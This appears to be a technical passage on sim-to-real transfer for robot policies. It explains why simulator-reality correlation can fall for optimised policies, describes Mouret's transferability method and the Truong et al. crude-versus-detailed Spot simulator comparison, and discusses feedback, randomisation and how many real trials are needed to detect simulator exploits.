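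A simulator that ranks a varied set of policies accurately may rank optimised policies poorly, because they differ less in true quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 across a set of policies, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Simulated and true scores then have a correlation of about 0.89. If training leaves only good policies, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the same errors reduce the correlation to about 0.37. Optimisation also favours policies with large positive errors, so the errors among the remaining policies are unlikely to stay the same size.

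Mouret and colleagues could observe this directly because their robot's gait depended on only two numbers. They tested 5,500 settings in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulation had four main regions of high-scoring gaits, while reality seemed to have one, and the high-scoring areas overlapped in only part of one region. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, but an optimiser using only simulated distance had no basis for favouring them. One of the other regions scored well in simulation and very badly on the robot.

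This objection applies less to the recent studies of ranking than to reinforcement learning. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes an influential method of this kind as intended for policies trained on real data and only tested in simulation. Such policies have had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator. The Habitat models were trained in simulation, but Kadian and colleagues kept them fixed while tuning the test settings. A new model trained for hundreds of millions of steps under the tuned settings might learn to exploit another flaw, which would lower the correlation again.

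Mouret and colleagues made the search avoid gaits that the simulator modelled inaccurately. Every 20 generations, they tested one gait on the robot and recorded how much its path differed from the simulated one. They used these results to predict the mismatch for other gaits, then searched for gaits that combined a long simulated distance with a small predicted mismatch. With about ten real tests, this produced gaits that worked better on the robot than those found by optimising in simulation alone or directly on the robot with 20 tests.

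*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) points out that the method can find only policies that behave similarly in simulation and reality, which tends to exclude very dynamic gaits. Mouret and colleagues' search also missed the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres.

A simulator can be inaccurate without harm in states that no good policy visits, and Aljalbout and colleagues cite results in which a model that was accurate near high-reward behaviour worked better than one with uniform accuracy. But a correlation between simulated and real results that was measured on one set of policies may not hold for policies later optimised in the same simulator. Designers should measure it again on the newest and highest-scoring policies, with enough real runs to tell them apart. *RoboWorld* (2026), which evaluates robot policies in a learned simulator,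 found that its correlation with real results improved as the number of trials increased.

### Why crude simulators still produce working robots

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph et al., 2022) compared a very crude simulation with a detailed one. In both, a policy set how fast a four-legged robot should move and turn, once per second. The crude simulation had no legs, forces or friction. It moved the robot directly to where the command would take it, or left it in place if the move would cause a collision. The detailed one simulated leg torques and contacts 240 times a second in the Bullet physics engine.

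They then tested the policies on a real Spot in a furnished lobby, with 15 episodes for each training method:

| Training simulation | Success on the real robot | Commands per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Crude, in Habitat | 100% | 26 |
| Detailed, in Habitat | 40% | 108 |
| Detailed, in another simulator, iGibson | 67% | 77 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The crude simulation ran so much faster that policies trained in it could learn from about ten times as much experience, and the policies trained with simulated leg physics overfitted to it. Both probably contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate them. A fairer test of overfitting would give both kinds of policy the same number of training steps.

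If Spot moves at 0.5 metres per second while turning at 0.3 radians per second, its true path is an arc. The crude simulator moves it in a straight line along its initial heading for a full second, which creates an integration error of about 7.5 centimetres. This error matters little because the robot succeeds if it stops within 42.5 centimetres of the goal.

Feedback keeps such errors from building up. After each move, the policy receives the robot's actual position relative to the goal and can correct its course. If every move added 7.5 centimetres of error in the same direction and the policy never corrected it, the robot would be 1.5 metres off after 20 moves. If the policy removed half of the existing error before each new one, the total error would never exceed 15 centimetres. Spot's own controller also handled balance and foot placement, so the policy never needed accurate leg physics.

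Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. It needs a robot with a reliable built-in controller, and it can't teach a robot to walk or manipulate small objects, because those skills depend on forces the crude simulation leaves out.

Policies that control the legs directly need other protection. Aljalbout and colleagues say it is common to penalise large actions and sudden changes in action. The reward for Spot's running policy also penalised joint acceleration, torque, slipping feet and hard footfalls. Such penalties discourage the violent motion that many artifacts depend on, even if the designer added them only to protect the motors.

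Randomisation can make a policy tolerate errors even when nobody has identified their cause. Miller and colleagues varied the ground friction and the robot's mass, and pushed the robot at random, changing its speed by up to half a metre per second. The real robot then recovered from slips on soapy plastic sheets. A policy that can recover from a push may also cope with a slightly wrong contact force, since both change the robot's speed unexpectedly. But randomisation doesn't remove an artifact that every simulated world shares.

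### What successful transfer shows

Success on a real robot, like success in a second simulator, shows only that the policy can perform the task without an artifact. The policy may still have gained reward from one in training. The Habitat model that used colour images and trained with sliding transferred to the robot, but it scored 0.61 there and 0.80 in simulation. Switching off sliding in the simulation lowered its score to 0.64, so sliding had inflated the simulated score and explains most of the gap.

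Equal scores in simulation and reality don't rule out an exploit either, because errors can cancel. Suppose a solver error adds 10 points to a policy's simulated return, and a simulated floor that is too slippery takes 10 away. The two scores would then match, but correcting the floor friction alone would make the simulated score 10 points too high. A policy can even perform better on hardware. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, the iGibson policy succeeded in 20% of episodes in a simulated copy of the lobby and 67% in the real one.

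A real robot differs from the simulator in many ways at once, so a refinement test is still useful after a successful transfer, and a failed transfer doesn't prove that the policy exploited an artifact. Spot's first running policy, for example, fell short mainly because of its motor model.

The number of real trials also limits what a successful test can show. If an exploit causes a dangerous movement in one episode out of ten, a robot has about a 21% chance of completing 15 trials without making it. Ruling out a problem that common with 95% confidence takes 29 trials in which the movement never occurs.
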